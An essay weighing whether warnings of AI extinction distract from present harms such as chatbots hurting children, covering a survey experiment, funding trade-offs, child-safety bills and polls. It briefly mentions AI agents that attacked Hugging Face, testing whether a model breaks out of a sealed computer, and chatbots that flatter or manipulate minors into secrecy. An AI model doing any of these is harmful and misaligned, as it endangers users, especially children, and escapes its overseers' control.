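In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative when the beliefs it covers are so loosely connected. Even if the history is accurate, bad origins don't make a safety test worthless. Gebru and Torres make a better argument in the abstract of their 2024 paper, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use but can't properly test something as undefined as "artificial general intelligence", so we should ask whether anyone ought to build it. MIRI asks the same question, but for reasons Gebru and Torres would reject.

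### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

Each participant read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either extinction, present harm or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

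If talk of extinction distracts people from present harm, those who read about extinction should have rated present harm lower. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| Rating | First experiment to measure it | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, inconclusive |
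| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | +0.36, inconclusive | +0.07, inconclusive |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, inconclusive |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points. It fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear when they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new people. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harm than an existential catastrophe.

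This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. However, the researchers don't include harm to children from chatbots among these problems. They also measured reactions to one set of headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

Participants could also rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a Senate committee has limited time, and any it spends on extinction can't be spent on chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as settling the matter and suggests that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That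 assumption seems fair for voters, since those who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others, but the study didn't examine committees or foundations.

### Does the money come from today's children?

Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI alignment research. We can't tell from this who lost out, because we don't know what else the foundation would have funded. A group that campaigns about chatbots may never have had a chance of getting the money.

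Children who need mosquito nets probably had a chance of benefiting from the $336 million, because effective altruists have long funded nets and most people who die of malaria are young children. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life saved, that money would save about 84,000 people.

Alignment research might save living children too, so we can compare the two without counting anyone not yet born. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and supposed that $1 billion would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. If such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive now, the money saves

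0.1% × 1% × 8 billion = 80,000 lives

on average. Spent on nets, it saves 250,000. On these figures a donor who chooses AI safety needs people not yet born to justify the choice, and today's children pay for it.

At Ord's higher risk estimate of 10%, the same $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 8 million living people, far more than nets would. The two save the same number at a risk of about 0.3%, just below the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. This calculation slightly favours AI safety, because many people alive now will die of something else before 2100. It also depends on a guess about what $1 billion can achieve. Even so, concern for later generations can compete with saving children now, though the competition largely disappears if the pessimists are right about AI.

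### Who gains from talk of catastrophe?

Loi and his co-authors think longtermism is convenient for AI companies. They argue that if AI stays under control, the companies lose nothing by having worried about it, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the companies can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for chatbots that manipulate people. Loi and his co-authors also note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access to the senator, but not of what the adviser recommended.

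*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and questions each step. One step is that such talk makes AI look powerful and so attracts investors. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush to build more AI then frightened people. The paper does accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harm.

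How convenient the warnings are depends on what the people giving them propose. Crary's complaint that longtermists leave the economic system alone applies much more to a research grant than to MIRI's proposed ban, which would limit what the leading companies can sell.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has made a narrower charge that is harder to answer. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he told a hearing on 30 September that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity. He objected that the executives who warn about it also support an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules. He wanted to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". Amodei can correctly answer that companies can't agree to slow down without some relief from antitrust law, but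 that doesn't rule out a financial motive.

### The campaign over chatbots

Hawley had already taken up the cause of children and chatbots. In September 2025 he chaired a Senate hearing at which Adam Raine's father and Sewell Setzer's mother testified about their sons' deaths. Adam, who was 16, had been talking to ChatGPT, and Sewell, who was 14, had become attached to a companion chatbot.

The chatbot campaign has produced so many bills partly because a bereaved parent can tell senators which product her son used and which company made it, while nobody can give that kind of evidence about a possible catastrophe in 2040.

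Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act of 2025 would require age verification and parental consent before children could use chatbots. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for chatbot companies (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A month later Husted and Senator Andy Kim proposed banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

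None of these was law when the Senate left for the midterm elections in the autumn. In June the House had passed a wider package on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of which covered chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

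The House and Senate disagree mainly about a "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to prevent harms to minors such as sexual exploitation and suicidal behaviour. The House would only require platforms to have reasonable policies for dealing with such harms. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill at the end of September because he thinks a duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The delay was unrelated to concerns about human extinction.

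States have moved faster. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills by August. New York's governor signed one of the strictest on 28 October, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, it bars companies from offering minors 12 kinds of feature. A chatbot may not claim to be human, flatter a child, or encourage a child to keep their conversations secret. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt* reports that a technology trade association sees the law as a limit on free speech and fears that teenagers will lose access to education.

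Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns of a "moral panic" and a patchwork of conflicting state laws. She would prefer better parental controls and rules aimed at documented harms.

The campaign grew during the same years that extinction became a common subject in the news. It might have grown faster without talk of extinction, but it is hard to argue that such talk stopped it from growing.

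### What do parents and teenagers want?

Most adults support the campaign. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports a poll of 2,000 voting-age Americans. Asked what Congress should put first, 90% chose "guardrails to protect children" over preventing states from passing AI laws that could burden technology companies. 90% also agreed that families should be able to sue an AI company if its product contributed to their child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis, addiction or similar harm.

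The institute opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, and its poll question pitted suicidal children against technology companies. The poll didn't offer protection from a global catastrophe as an option, so it doesn't show which danger respondents would put first.

The National Parents Union's *Parents Want Guardrails in the Age of AI* reports more mixed support. In its polling, 76% of parents support age verification when someone opens an account, but only 51% think families should have the right to sue. Despite the flyer's title, these questions were about social media, and the flyer links to surveys from 2024. Wording may explain most of the gap between 51% and 90%, since the union asked about "dangerous content" and the institute listed suicide and psychosis.

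Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than their parents. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 539 teenagers and 557 parents in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, conducted for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families. In the long term, 59% of the teenagers expected AI to help society, compared with 40% of the parents, while 42% of the parents expected it to do harm. The share of hopeful teenagers ranged from 48% in the Netherlands to 77% in Spain (Common Sense Media, 2026).

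Part of the gap may come from parents misjudging what their children do. One parent in five thought teenagers used AI for companionship, but only 5% of teenagers said they did. The true share of teenagers could be higher, because the pollsters reached them through their parents, and teenagers may not want to admit to using AI this way if a parent might see their answers.

The teenagers are hopeful, but they don't oppose regulation. Among them, 54% worry about becoming too dependent on AI, 73% want companies to test AI tools before releasing them to people their age, and 68% support age checks that would restrict their own access. The survey didn't ask about extinction, so we can't tell whether they share Roher's fears for his son.

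### Do the two causes need the same measures?

A measure that protects a teenager from a chatbot may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the reverse is also true.

| Measure | Protects children from chatbots now? | Lowers the risk of catastrophe? | Helps with both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Yes, if children can't easily get round them | No | No |
| Liability | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes | Partly | Yes, with different tests |
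| Limits on training | Hardly | Yes, if governments can enforce them | No |

Age checks control who uses a system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. The checks also burden adults, who may have to prove their age. Neither the Senate's online safety bill nor the matching part of the House package requires age checks, but Biometric Update reports that Congress's researchers expect some companies to introduce them anyway.

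Liability makes a company pay when its product does harm. Hawley proposes to apply this to AI agents, so that a company would have to pay if an agent it had recklessly designed crashed a hospital's emergency room. The same principle would let Adam Raine's parents sue. Liability works less well as the damage grows. A company worth $1 trillion whose agents cause $20 trillion of damage can lose only a twentieth of that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, no lawsuit would be possible. Liability therefore helps prevent catastrophe mainly by making smaller accidents expensive, which might push companies to fix the faults that cause them.

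Testing before release helps prevent both harm to children and catastrophe, but each danger needs its own test. To protect children, a tester might pose as a lonely 14-year-old for several weeks, because a chatbot that gives good answers on the first day may give bad ones on the thirtieth. To prevent a catastrophe, a tester would check whether the model breaks out of a sealed computer when it gets stuck on a task. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. One agency could run both, though a check at release would come too late to prevent an accident like July's.

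Limits on training would do little for a boy who already talks to a chatbot every night. MIRI's proposed ban would leave existing systems in use, and companies that could no longer compete by building smarter models might try harder to keep users attached.

Alignment research might help more than any of these suggest. Bengio worries that training rewards flattery, and New York has banned chatbots from flattering minors. A developer who learned to train models not to flatter would help lonely teenagers and might also make more powerful models easier to trust.

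### Have the two campaigns worked together?

Some groups, including the youth organisation Encode, work on both. The Institute for Family Studies campaigns on chatbots and has published polling that shows support for government safety tests for AI. Hawley rejects the executives' warnings, yet his liability bill would cover the kind of accident they warn about. In October he and Senator Richard Blumenthal returned to the subject of children, asking Google nine questions about how its AI affects students (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

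Both causes also benefit when states can pass their own AI laws. If Congress blocked all such laws, New York could lose its rules on chatbots, and California could no longer require safety plans for the largest models. The bill that Encode co-sponsored would have required those plans.

A compromise in Congress could set parents' groups against campaigners who fear extinction from AI. Suppose a bill gave parents the right to sue chatbot companies but stopped states from regulating how companies train their models. A parents' group might reasonably accept that, since it would protect children this year. To preserve the states' power to regulate training, the campaigners would have to ask senators to vote against a child-safety bill.
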